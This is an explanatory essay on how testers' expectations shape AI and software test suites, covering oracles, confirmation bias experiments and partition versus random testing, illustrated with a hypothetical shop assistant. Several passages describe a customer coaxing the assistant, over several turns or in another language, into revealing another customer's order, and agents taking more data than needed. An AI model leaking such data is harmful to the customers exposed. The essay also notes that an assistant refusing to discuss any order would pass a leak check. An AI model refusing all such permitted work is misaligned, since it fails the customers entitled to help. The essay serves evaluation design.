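# How developers' expectations decide which failures of AI systems get tested

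## What a test suite samples and where expectations enter

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. Developers test AI systems in much the same way, by giving a model questions or tasks and judging its responses. In both cases, developers have to decide what to try, what to count as a failure and when to stop, and these decisions depend on what they expect is likely to go wrong. Accurate expectations save a great deal of effort, but when expectations are wrong or incomplete, a system can pass thousands of tests and still fail at something nobody thought to check.

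### Inputs and oracles

A test suite is the collection of tests that developers run on a system. Each test needs an input and a way of judging the output, which testers call an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle may be a rule written in code, a person reading the output or, often with AI systems, another model.

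Choosing an input for a test is usually easier than knowing the correct output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of work on using language models as judges, illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester has to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400 to tell whether the answer is right.

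Now suppose the programmer never learned the rule about centuries and checks only whether the year divides by 4. The function is then wrong for three years in every four hundred, including 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100. A tester who doesn't know the rule either has no reason to try 1900. If they try it anyway, they record "true" as the correct answer, the program returns "true", and the test passes. Trying 2000 because round numbers tend to cause trouble doesn't reveal the bug either, since 2000 is a leap year under both rules. The tester's mistaken belief hides the bug by affecting both the choice of input and the oracle.

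### A shop assistant as an example

A shop's AI assistant answers customers' questions about orders, deliveries and refunds. It can search the order database, but it must never reveal another customer's order. The Korean and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes already test agents that do this kind of work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios they used, including one in which a pushy customer whose laptop is late demands the supplier's name and prices.

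The shop's authors test their rule with a long list of requests for somebody else's order. Some are polite, some are angry, some contain spelling mistakes, and in some the customer claims to be the other person's husband. The wording varies a great deal, but every request is in English and is a single message. All possible conversations fall into four classes, depending on whether they are in English and whether they have more than one turn (a turn is one message from the customer together with the reply).

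| | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | The customer asks outright for a neighbour's order. The suite covers this class in many wordings. | The customer asks about their own parcel, then about the delivery address, then about "the other order" that went there. Untested. |
| **Another language** | The customer makes the outright request in, say, Spanish. Untested. | The customer works towards the neighbour's order step by step in Spanish, or switches language halfway. Untested. |

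The assistant may behave well in the three untested classes, but the authors have no evidence about them, only a belief that a rule which holds for one English message will hold elsewhere. For language, that belief looks doubtful. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which several governments' institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages. English results were slightly safer overall, but only one of the models showed this advantage, and English did worse on some kinds of task. With 156 tasks per model and language, each run once, the exercise is too small to support firm conclusions about any particular language, but it does give reason not to assume that English results represent the rest.

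### What a pass is evidence of

The input space is the set of all inputs a system could receive, and the failure region is the part of it on which the system behaves unacceptably. For the faulty leap-year function, the input space is all years and the failure region is the century years not divisible by 400. A suite exposes a failure only if at least one of its inputs lies in the failure region and the oracle rejects the resulting output. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* that the region's size and location are fixed but unknown before testing starts.

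Their survey also collects evidence that inputs which cause failures lie in blocks or strips more often than at isolated points. If an input passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so a suite of close neighbours reveals less than its number of tests suggests. Distance between inputs is easy to define for a program that takes numbers, but for conversations somebody has to decide what "close" means. The people who wrote the shop's tests have in effect decided that a rude English request is far from a polite one.

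A language model can respond to the same input with an acceptable answer on one run and a leak on the next, even when the setting that controls randomness is at zero. A conversation in the failure region can therefore pass a test.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considers a circuit, in a machine at his university, that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore only sample them, and may miss "whole classes" of critical multiplications. The circuit will perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. From this Dijkstra drew his much-repeated conclusion that testing can show the presence of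 bugs but never their absence.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives an exception to this conclusion. If a program has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. A computer can quickly check a leap-year function on every year up to 9999, but there is no complete list of possible conversations with a shop assistant to test.

The same limit applies to tests of models. *Bias Beyond English* (2023), a study of bias in programs that classify the sentiment of a text, warns that such tests can find the biases they look for but cannot rule out others. Statistical methods help with part of this problem. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain, and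 two models that clearly differ on the first may not clearly differ on the second. Because the wider population includes only similar questions, the shop's test writers could use these methods to estimate how their assistant handles English one-message requests they never wrote, but not how it handles requests in Spanish.

### Code tests, benchmarks, evaluations and red-teaming

People use the word "test" for several different activities. A code test runs a piece of a program and compares the result with an answer or condition the developer wrote down. Developers usually rerun it after every change. In the shop, a code test might check that the database refuses a lookup from a customer who has not logged in.

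A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored in a fixed way so that developers can compare models. The authors' list of English requests would become a benchmark if other shops adopted it. An evaluation is the broader exercise of measuring a system for a stated purpose, such as deciding whether the assistant is fit to handle customer data. It may draw on benchmarks, human judges and long simulated conversations. Usage varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise.

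Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail. A red-teamer can read the assistant's replies and adjust the next message, which isn't possible with a fixed list of messages. People agree on little else about what red-teaming involves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and found differences in their purpose, who took part and what the organizers published afterwards.

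The choice among these methods can change how risky an application appears. In a pilot, NIST (2025) tested applications with preset prompts, red-teaming and field testing, in which people used them as they might in ordinary life. One application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private information. The preset list for this task held three prompts, all about *Friends*. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, annotators' judgements of the dialogues came to 2.29 with the preset prompts, 3.75 under red-teaming and 3.58 in field testing. A meal-planning application scored worst with the preset prompts, at 6.30, compared with 3.74 under red-teaming and 3.56 in field testing. The annotators did not answer exactly the same questions in each setting, so the differences do not come from the inputs alone. Still, a developer with only the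 preset prompts would have thought the television application much safer than the meal planner, although the two scored almost the same under the other methods.

### Where expectations enter

Expectations get into a suite through the choice of inputs, through the definition of failure and through the decision to stop.

The choice of inputs is the most visible of these. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, argue that people who test language models get plenty of help with writing test cases but very little with deciding what the cases should be about. Left to intuition, testers tend to search near problems they have already found. In the experiment, 20 graduate students tested a model that judged whether a text was for or against feminism, or for or against action on climate change. Without a tool that suggested topics, they increasingly returned to groups of ideas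 they had already covered, yet they found failing cases about as fast as they did with the tool. A narrow search can therefore feel productive. The people writing the shop's tests might find a leak or two by rewording English requests and take this as a sign that they are looking in the right place.

Deciding what counts as failure is less objective than it looks. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Where the written specification doesn't cover a case, the last resort is a person with informal expectations. These expectations differ between people. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) describes software engineering as partly a social process, in which one engineer's oracle may not match another's.

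Suppose the shop's assistant looks up the neighbour's order, reads it, and then declines to discuss it. An oracle that checks only the reply will pass this. An oracle that also checks the database queries might fail it, but only if its developers thought to count needless lookups as a failure. Baek and colleagues ran into this problem. They began with three concerns: recognising sensitive data, sending it only to the right people and obeying company policy. After reading the records of what the agents had done, they added two more, taking more information than the task needs and entering records outside the task. An oracle can also pass an assistant that is too cautious, since one that refuses to discuss any order never leaks one. Baek and colleagues therefore scored correctness separately, and marked a safety check "not applicable" when the agent never reached the step where it could have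 leaked data.

Disagreement remains when models do the judging. Seah and colleagues had two models judge the agents' behaviour alongside human annotators, and the models differed from the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language. When some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans called that a failure, but the models sometimes marked it as a pass. The institutes' own staff could not agree on what a pass would be for a few tasks, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

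Testers stop when they run out of money or time, or earlier if they believe that more tests would tell them little. After enough refusals in a row, the shop's testers conclude that the next wording will be refused too. They are probably right about the next wording, but that doesn't show that other kinds of tests would tell them little. Expectations also decide which results get a second look. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs and confirming that results fall broadly in the expected range before starting the full run. This is a sensible way to catch broken test code, but it also means that a wrong score is more likely to be reported if it matches expectations, because testers investigate the scores that surprise them.

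### Blind spots and deliberate choices

Leaving things out can be reasonable, because every tester has a budget and it makes sense to spend it first on the failures that look most likely or most serious. The shop's authors might know that most customers write one message in English, test that class first, and put the other three on a list for next month. Their ranking may turn out to be wrong, but they chose it deliberately, knowing that the assistant could fail on the other classes too.

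A blind spot is a part of the failure region that goes untested because the developers did not think of it or did not think it mattered. Suppose an assistant breaks a rule against leaking information when customers write in Spanish, and no test covers Spanish. The developers have a blind spot if it never occurred to them that a customer might write in Spanish, or if they considered it but assumed that a model which understands a rule in English understands it in every language. If the assistant does follow the rule in Spanish, the lack of Spanish tests is not a blind spot, because there is no failure for them to miss.

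There is no sharp line between not thinking a failure mattered and thinking it mattered less, and the finished suite looks the same in both cases. To tell which happened, one has to ask the developers or read what they wrote down at the time. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for red teams that also help here: why did the team put this vulnerability ahead of others, and how much risk would it accept? Developers who made a choice can answer, and someone can notice when their answer goes out of date. If the shop starts selling in Mexico, they can see from a note reading "Spanish: later" which tests to write next, while developers who never thought about language have no such note.

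## Why testers check what they expect: experiments on people

A tester who is short of time has to skip some checks. Experiments suggest that people also tend to check what they already expect, even when a different check would take no more time or effort. Much of the research on this habit among software testers builds on a puzzle about three numbers.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find the rule, a student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said after every set whether it followed the rule. He asked the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

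The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. One 19-year-old student took 17 minutes and five announcements to get there.

| Sets she tried | Her reasons | Answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; 1, 3, 5 | Even numbers in order, or two added each time | All conform | Add two each time. Wrong. |
| 2, 6, 10; 1, 50, 99 | The middle number is the average of the other two | Both conform | The middle number is the average of the other two. Wrong. |
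| 3, 10, 17; 0, 3, 6 | The same number added each time | Both conform | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount. Wrong. |
| 12, 8, 4 | The same number subtracted each time | Does not conform | Add the same number each time. Wrong. |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order of size | Conforms | Any three numbers in order of size. Right. |

The numbers in each of her first four sets went up by two. Each "yes" fitted her theory, but it also fitted the true rule and many others, so she grew more confident without learning anything that distinguished them. Her next three rules were similar, and she may have thought she was changing her theory when she was mostly rewording it. The set 1, 4, 9 broke every rule she had announced so far, and it settled the matter at once.

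To refute a rule that is too narrow, a student needs a "yes" for a set that the rule excludes. Looking for a "no" would not have been enough. The set 12, 8, 4 doesn't go up by two, so a "no" for it is consistent with "add two each time".

Only six of the 29 students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22 whose first rule was wrong. One of the six tried a reversed run, a doubling series and a set with a repeated number before he answered. Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that contained the reason they had given for their first set.

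Some of this may come from the task. Wason had asked for as few sets as possible, which discourages extra checks, and he accepted that students used to number puzzles might assume there could be only one answer. Many people also drop the habit once somebody tells them they are wrong. Ten of the 13 students who announced a single wrong rule got it right at the next attempt. Software testers often have nobody to tell them, so if all their tests pass, they are in the same position as the student after her fourth set.

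### When positive tests find the error

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of "confirmation bias", a tendency to look for support for one's beliefs and avoid refutation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this interpretation confused that tendency with a "positive test strategy", which means testing a hypothesis on cases where one expects it to hold. Wason's students followed this strategy. Such a test can still refute the hypothesis, but whether it ever will depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

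Suppose a student believes the rule is "increasing by two". The table shows what can happen under three different true rules.

| True rule | Sets that go up by two | Sets that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers (the student's rule is too narrow) | 6, 8, 10 conforms, and so will every other such set. The error stays hidden. | 2, 4, 7 conforms. The student's rule is refuted. |
| Any three even numbers (the rules overlap) | 1, 3, 5 does not conform. Refuted. | 4, 6, 2 conforms. Refuted. |
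| Consecutive even numbers (the student's rule is too broad) | 1, 3, 5 does not conform. Refuted. | 2, 4, 7 does not conform, and neither will any other such set. The error stays hidden. |

Wason deliberately created the situation in the first row, where positive tests cannot fail. In the last row, the advice to "try something you think won't work" would be useless.

The leap-year bug belongs in the last row because the rule "divisible by 4" is too broad. Testing odd years will never expose the mistake, but testing years divisible by 4 can, if the programmer checks the answers against a calendar.

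If the assistant also leaks in Spanish, the shop's testers are in the first row, because their list of English requests reflects too narrow an idea of where it fails. More English requests will never correct that idea, so they would have to try requests they expect to cause no trouble, such as ones in Spanish.

People usually don't know which row they are in. Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis in that situation. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have some property, and suppose the hypothesis picks out the same share, though not exactly the same cases. The number of cases it wrongly includes must equal the number it wrongly leaves out. A positive test checks a case from the share *p* that the hypothesis picks out, where the wrongly included cases are, and a negative test checks one from the remaining 1 − *p*, where the wrongly omitted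 cases are. The positive test is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as the negative test to find an error.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs make a program fail, and a tester's theory predicts that 100 inputs will fail, of which 60 do. A positive test, which tries an input the theory predicts will fail, has a 40 in 100 chance of contradicting the theory. A negative test, which tries one of the other inputs, has a 40 in 900 chance, or one ninth of that. Since people mostly investigate fairly rare things, such as diseases or planets, Klayman and Ha conclude that positive testing is often a reasonable default.

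That argument shows that positive tests are not always a mistake, but it depends on the hypothesis picking out about as many inputs as actually fail. Suppose instead that 300 inputs fail and the hypothesis picks out only 100 inputs, all of which fail. Positive tests then cannot contradict the hypothesis, while a negative test has a 200 in 900 chance, or about 22%, of doing so. A tester who has thought of only one way for a system to fail may well be in this position.

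People can also solve Wason's puzzle without giving up positive tests. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by the psychologist Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who kept Wason's rule but labelled increasing sets of numbers "DAX" and all other sets "MED". Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle far more often. They treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests on each. A tester might get a similar benefit from writing descriptions of both the failures and the correct behaviour, then looking for examples of each.

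It also matters whether people are testing their own idea. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses, as in Wason's task. Someone reviewing a colleague's tests is closer to the first situation, and the author of the tests to the second.

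### From number puzzles to software

Psychologists first showed the positive test strategy mostly with abstract puzzles. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, looked for it in functional testing, where the tester works from a written specification of what the program should do and doesn't need to see the code. In two experiments, people with varying expertise mostly tested only the functions the specification described. Calikli and Bener (2013), in *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, summarise the finding by saying that positive tests were four times as likely as negative ones.

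Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The expert group consisted of senior and graduate students in computer science, so we can infer little about the effect of 20 years of professional experience. Fuller specifications helped in only one of the two experiments.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, again varied the testers' expertise and the detail of the specification, and also varied whether the program contained errors. The barest specification only sketched the features, a fuller one described what the program did with valid inputs, and the fullest also covered invalid inputs. Positive test bias appeared in every condition, but was somewhat weaker among the more expert testers and with the fuller specifications. In some cases the bias was stronger when the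 program contained errors, but the effect of errors was too inconsistent to support a general conclusion.

In a second study, the same researchers had people talk aloud while testing. The specification drove their hypotheses. This helps explain why fuller specifications were of some use. A tester who reads what should happen when somebody types letters into a number field is more likely to try letters. It also means that testers inherit the omissions of whoever writes the specification. If the shop's specification never mentions languages, a tester can work through every line of it and try only English.

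### What time pressure changes

Psychologists had found that criminal investigators under time pressure stuck more closely to their first beliefs about a case, and deadlines might affect testers in the same way. *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) reports an experiment in which 42 master's students in Finland designed tests on paper for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. Half the students had 30 minutes and repeated reminders of the time left, while the other half had an hour and no reminders.

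The researchers called a test "consistent" if it checked something in the specification, and "inconsistent" if it went beyond the specification. Suppose the only requirement in a specification is that a phone-number field accepts digits. Typing digits is a consistent test, and checking whether the field accepts a plus sign for an international number is an inconsistent one.

Both groups wrote far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones. The group with an hour produced 197 usable tests and the hurried group 174, and consistent tests accounted for 21 of the 23-test difference. The hurried students felt more time pressure, with a median rating of 83 out of 100 against 55 in the other group, but time pressure had no significant effect on the bias in this experiment.

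In every lecture before the experiment, the teachers had encouraged the students to think up inconsistent tests. The experiment had no comparison group without this encouragement, so it may have helped a little, but it didn't remove the imbalance. This is a reason to doubt Salman's advice that testers should become more aware of their own bias.

Forty-two people is a small sample for detecting a modest effect, so Salman, Turhan and colleagues ran three replications and analysed them together with the original (*Confirmation bias and time pressure*, 2023). Across the four experiments, testers again favoured consistent tests, and this time the pooled results showed that time pressure significantly increased the bias. Results differed between sites, and none of the measured site characteristics explained why. Time pressure therefore probably makes the bias worse, but testers with plenty of time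 show it too, so extending deadlines would not be enough to eliminate it.

For *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* (2022), Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed 12 testers and identified 20 influences on whether they try to confirm that a program works or try to break it. By the testers' accounts, time pressure pushed them towards confirming and strengthened other influences in that direction. Experience and having other project members review the tests made them more inclined to try to break the program. All 12 worked in one setting, with dedicated testing teams, and the study did not cover developers who test their own code.

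Interviews also depend on people knowing how they behave under pressure, which they may not. Another experiment in Salman's thesis studied how 87 novice professionals judged their own testing performance. According to the University of Oulu's summary of the thesis, published under the same title, time pressure changed the testers' actual performance but not their judgements of it.

### Whether a "consistent" test is a biased one

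Counting consistent tests is a rough way to measure a state of mind. A student may write them first because they cover what the customer asked for, then run out of ideas or patience. Six of the students who had an hour for MusicFone stopped early. Most of the 42 students had less than six months' testing experience, and the application was new to them. They also never ran their tests, so none of them saw an unusual input break something, which might have encouraged them to try more.

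Researchers also disagree about which tests count as confirming a tester's expectations. Suppose a specification requires a phone-number field to reject letters, and a tester types some letters. Leventhal and her colleagues counted tests with invalid inputs as negative. In the MusicFone experiment, the same test would be consistent because the specification mentions it. Under the MusicFone definition, if a specification covered everything the program should and should not do, every useful test would be consistent, and a thorough tester would appear completely biased.

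The MusicFone researchers also gave each student a bias score. They listed all the tests they considered possible, 18 consistent and 50 inconsistent. A student's score was the share of the consistent tests they had written minus the share of the inconsistent tests, with zero meaning no bias. A student who wrote six of each would score 6/18 − 6/50, or about 0.21, and count as biased. To score zero, students had to write nearly three inconsistent tests for each consistent one. The researchers' own expectations also affected the list. They had first listed only 37 inconsistent tests, and added the other 13 after students wrote tests they hadn't thought of. The plain counts avoid this problem and still show a large preference for consistent tests.

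There is a similar dispute about the puzzles behind this research. *A common factor underlying confirmation bias in hypothesis testing tasks*, a study with 200 participants, calls it unclear whether such tasks reveal a bias towards confirmation or something else, such as a bias towards positive information. The difference matters less for the quality of a test suite than for psychology, because either tendency would leave the same inputs untried. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Warning people against defending their beliefs won't help much if they simply found the positive cases easier to think of.

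### Bias and defects

The missing tests matter mainly if they would have found defects. Calikli and Bener looked for a link between developers' reasoning and the defects in their software. They gave developers Wason's number task, along with written questions based on another of his puzzles, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. They calculated bias scores from the answers and used them to predict which parts of a program would have defects. The data came from five projects, four at Turkey's largest mobile phone company and one at a large Turkish maker of business software.

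The bias scores alone predicted defects as well as measurements of the code did, and as well as records of how much the code had changed. This doesn't show that biased testing caused the defects, because the scores came from a few logic puzzles, and someone who does badly on those may also write more bugs. Hegde, in *Cognitive Heuristics in Software Engineering*, found that testers with low confirmation bias got better overall results, but those testers may also have been better at the job for other reasons.

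Comparing tests avoids some of this difficulty. Causevic, Shukla and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, randomly assigned volunteers at the Indian software company Infosys to write tests before the code (test-driven development, or TDD), to use TDD with negative testing added, or to write tests after the code. Negative tests made up 29% of the total but revealed 71% of the defects that the tests found, so the average negative test revealed about six times as many defects as the average positive one.

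The ratio probably overstates what a developer would gain by replacing positive tests with negative ones. In test-driven development, programmers work on the code until their tests pass, so positive tests may have led them to fix defects in the ordinary cases before anyone counted. Still, the participants were employees of a software company, and they too wrote significantly fewer negative tests than positive ones, even though the experimenters had assigned one of the three groups to negative testing. Once a team's tests cover the stated requirements, a test that goes beyond them is likely to be more useful than another test of the same requirements.

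### The same test of a language model

Developers increasingly have language models write their tests, and these models may also show confirmation bias. In *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM*, Salman, Waseem and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4.0 design functional tests and looked for the bias, which they had already studied in people. The conference programme entry for the paper describes the result as "preliminary experimental evidence" that the model showed it too.

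This result comes from one model, which is now old, and the doubts about consistent tests as a measure also apply. A model may write tests for whatever its instructions describe without having a belief to confirm. Salman and colleagues propose a system of cooperating agents to reduce the bias, but they designed it by analysis, and its effect remains to be shown.

A developer who gives a model the specification and asks for tests may therefore get a longer suite with the same omissions. If the developer gives it the program's code instead, the model may treat bugs as correct behaviour and write tests that the buggy code passes.

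## When expectations help a tester and when they hurt

A tester who believes that failures are common in one part of the input space can put more tests there. If the belief is right, those tests will probably find a failure sooner than random tests would, but if it is wrong, they can do much worse. A simple model, which researchers have argued over since the 1980s, shows how large both effects can be.

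### Two formulas

Random testing here means drawing inputs at random from those the system will meet in use. Suppose a share *t* of them makes the system fail. One test passes with probability 1 − *t*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *t*)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − t)^n

In directed testing, the tester divides the input space into classes and decides how many tests each class gets. The research literature calls this partition testing when the classes don't overlap. Within a class, the tester still picks inputs at random. If class 1 fails at rate t₁ and gets n₁ tests, all of those pass with probability (1 − t₁)^n₁. Multiplying over all *k* classes gives the chance that every test passes, so the chance of finding a failure is

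1 − (1 − t₁)^n₁ × (1 − t₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − tₖ)^nₖ

A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so each rate for the shop's assistant is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation goes wrong in a single run.

### The shop assistant in numbers

Suppose the shop's four classes of conversation have the following shares of use and failure rates. The numbers are invented, and the testers don't know them.

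| Class | Share of use | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one turn | 40% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| English, several turns | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Another language, one turn | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Another language, several turns | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |

The last column adds up to *t* = 1.3%. With a budget of 100 tests, the two formulas give these results:

| How the testers spend 100 tests | Chance that all pass | Chance of finding a failure |
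|---|---|---|
| At random from real use | 0.987^100 = 0.270 | 73% |
| 90 and 10 in the two English classes | 0.999^90 × 0.998^10 = 0.914 × 0.980 = 0.896 | 10% |
| 50 in the worst class, 50 anywhere else | At most 0.9^50 = 0.005 | Over 99% |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10, in proportion to use | 0.961 × 0.942 × 0.818 × 0.349 = 0.258 | 74% |

The testers who trust English do far worse than a tester with no opinion. At the same nine-to-one mix, they would need about 1,190 tests to match the results of 100 random ones. A tester who correctly suspects the worst class can match those results with 13 tests.

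### Why early comparisons found little difference

Testers used to regard random testing as about the worst method available. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, challenged this view with simulated programs. Each program had 25 or 50 classes of inputs, and directed testing ran one test in each class. A class had a 2% chance of failing on over 98% of its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9%. Directed testing was only slightly better, as 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 directed ones. If dividing up the input space takes any real work, random testing could easily be more efficient.

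Hamlet and Taylor (1990) found this result so surprising that they tried to overturn it in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. They varied the number of classes, the tests per class and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as directed testing. They also worked out an extreme case in which all classes are equally likely in use, each gets one test, and one class always fails while the others never do. Directed testing is then certain to find the failure. With *k* classes, *k* random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is about 37% when *k* is large, so random testing finds it about 63% of the time.

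The simulated testers did not know which classes were failure-prone, which explains much of the result. The gap between directed and random testing widened when Hamlet and Taylor made failure-prone classes rarer in use, because running one test per class then tested those classes more heavily than random choice would. At one setting, directed testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%, compared with 68% and 58% without the change. Making the inputs within each class behave more alike, which many testers had thought was the purpose of classes, mattered much less. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that directed testing gains its advantage only by sampling more where failures can occur.

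Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which means giving extra tests to code that is likely to be bad, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer, one with a history of failures, or one that a designer feels uneasy about. These are expectations too, but most of them rest on the project's history and don't require the tester to guess the bug. They also recognized that such advice is limited, because although some set of classes would expose every fault in a program, testers can't identify those classes while the faults are unknown.

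### Proportional sampling

Even a tester with no information about failures can make directed testing at least as likely as random testing to find one, by using classes of equal size and running the same number of tests in each. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) shows that this holds wherever the failures are. If the failures are also spread equally among the classes, the two methods are equally likely to find one.

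Real classes are rarely the same size. Chen and Yu (1994) showed that the guarantee still holds if the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, set out the conditions. The classes must not overlap and must together cover every input. Both methods must run the same total number of tests and pick inputs independently, with repeats allowed. Chen and colleagues measure a class by how many inputs it contains and treat all inputs as equally likely. The same mathematics applies when classes are measured by their share of use, as in the shop, if testers also pick inputs within each class in proportion to how often they occur in use.

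A random test's chance of passing is the ordinary average of the classes' pass rates, weighted by size, which is 0.987 in the shop. With proportional tests, the corresponding figure per test is the geometric mean with the same weights, about 0.9865. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so proportional tests are never more likely to all pass than the same number of random tests. The two figures are equal only when every class fails at the same rate.

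Proportional allocation is also the only allocation with this guarantee for every program. Suppose the shop's testers run 25 tests in each class. With the failure rates above, they find a failure 95% of the time, up from 74%. If the rates are reversed, so that the most common class fails 10% of the time and the rarest 0.1%, they still find a failure 95% of the time, but random testing finds one 98.8% of the time and proportional testing 99.0%. Choosing equal allocation means assuming that rare classes fail more often than common ones, which may be a good assumption.

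Exact proportions often require fractions of a test. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with one test per class, then giving each further test to the class with the lowest ratio of tests to size. This loses the strict guarantee but stays close to it. They also describe an experiment on published programs with planted errors, where running one test in each of several equal-sized classes beat random testing by about 7.5% on average. The gains ranged from statistically undetectable to 27%.

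Simeon Ntafos, who co-wrote the 1984 simulation study, objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes a stronger method work more like a weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that directed testing isn't always stronger, and that proportional sampling still puts at least one test in every class, including small ones that random tests would probably miss. They also said they had never called it the best method. In the shop example, it raises the chance of success from 73% to 74%, a small gain for the work of listing all the classes. A tester with good evidence that one class contains failures should put more tests there and give up proportional sampling's guarantee.

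### When the failure rates are uncertain

These comparisons assume fixed failure rates, but a tester doesn't know in advance how often each class will fail. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated the rates as random quantities and found that fixing them had systematically favoured random testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, the worst case for directed testing is when they are known and equal. Directed testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where *k* is the number of classes.

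To see where the factor of *k* comes from, suppose one of four classes makes up nearly all of use, and each class independently has a 1% chance of being completely broken. Four random tests almost certainly all land in the big class. The first shows whether that class is broken and the other three add nothing, so together they find a failure about 1% of the time. One test in each class finds a failure 3.9% of the time (1 − 0.99^4), nearly four times as often.

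Gutjahr's result assumes that failure rates in different classes are independent, which is unlikely here because the same language model answers all the shop's customers. But Gutjahr also found directed testing consistently better in a related model with dependent rates. The assumption of equal expected failure rates matters more, because spreading tests evenly can do worse than random testing if the most common class is also the most likely to be broken. Still, the result is a good reason to list classes even when nobody knows which is worst. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) had also called some of the earlier conclusions against partition testing incorrect.

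### What a directed test may cost

Comparing equal numbers of directed and random tests may be unfair, since a directed test usually takes more thought. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) considers a program with a single failure region. Let *d* be the chance that a directed test hits it and *q* the chance that a random use does. With equal numbers of tests, directed testing is better exactly when *d* > *q*. If the same budget allows D directed tests or R random ones, and both chances are small, the condition becomes *d* × D > *q* × R.

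Suppose the shop can write ten directed conversations for the price of sampling 100 at random. Even if its testers correctly identify the worst class and put all ten there, they have a 65% chance of finding a failure, compared with 73% for the random tests, because each directed conversation costs ten times as much.

Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, calculated how long a perfect directed method can spend on each test before random testing becomes faster. Their hypothetical method divides the inputs into classes whose members all fail or all pass, without identifying which classes fail, and tests each class exactly once. The goal is to test classes that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. They proved that random testing reaches this goal sooner on average if each directed test takes more than about 1/(e·x·(1 − x)) times as long as a random test, where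 e is roughly 2.718. For *x* = 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a directed one must take less than 41. For 99%, the limit is about 37.

The proof assumes that the input space is finite, that an input that fails once fails every time, and that the target *x* is at least 63%. A language model doesn't meet the second assumption, so the exact limits don't apply to the shop. A method that quickly covers 90% of inputs may also never reach a rare class with terrible failures, and the limit rises steeply as *x* approaches 100%.

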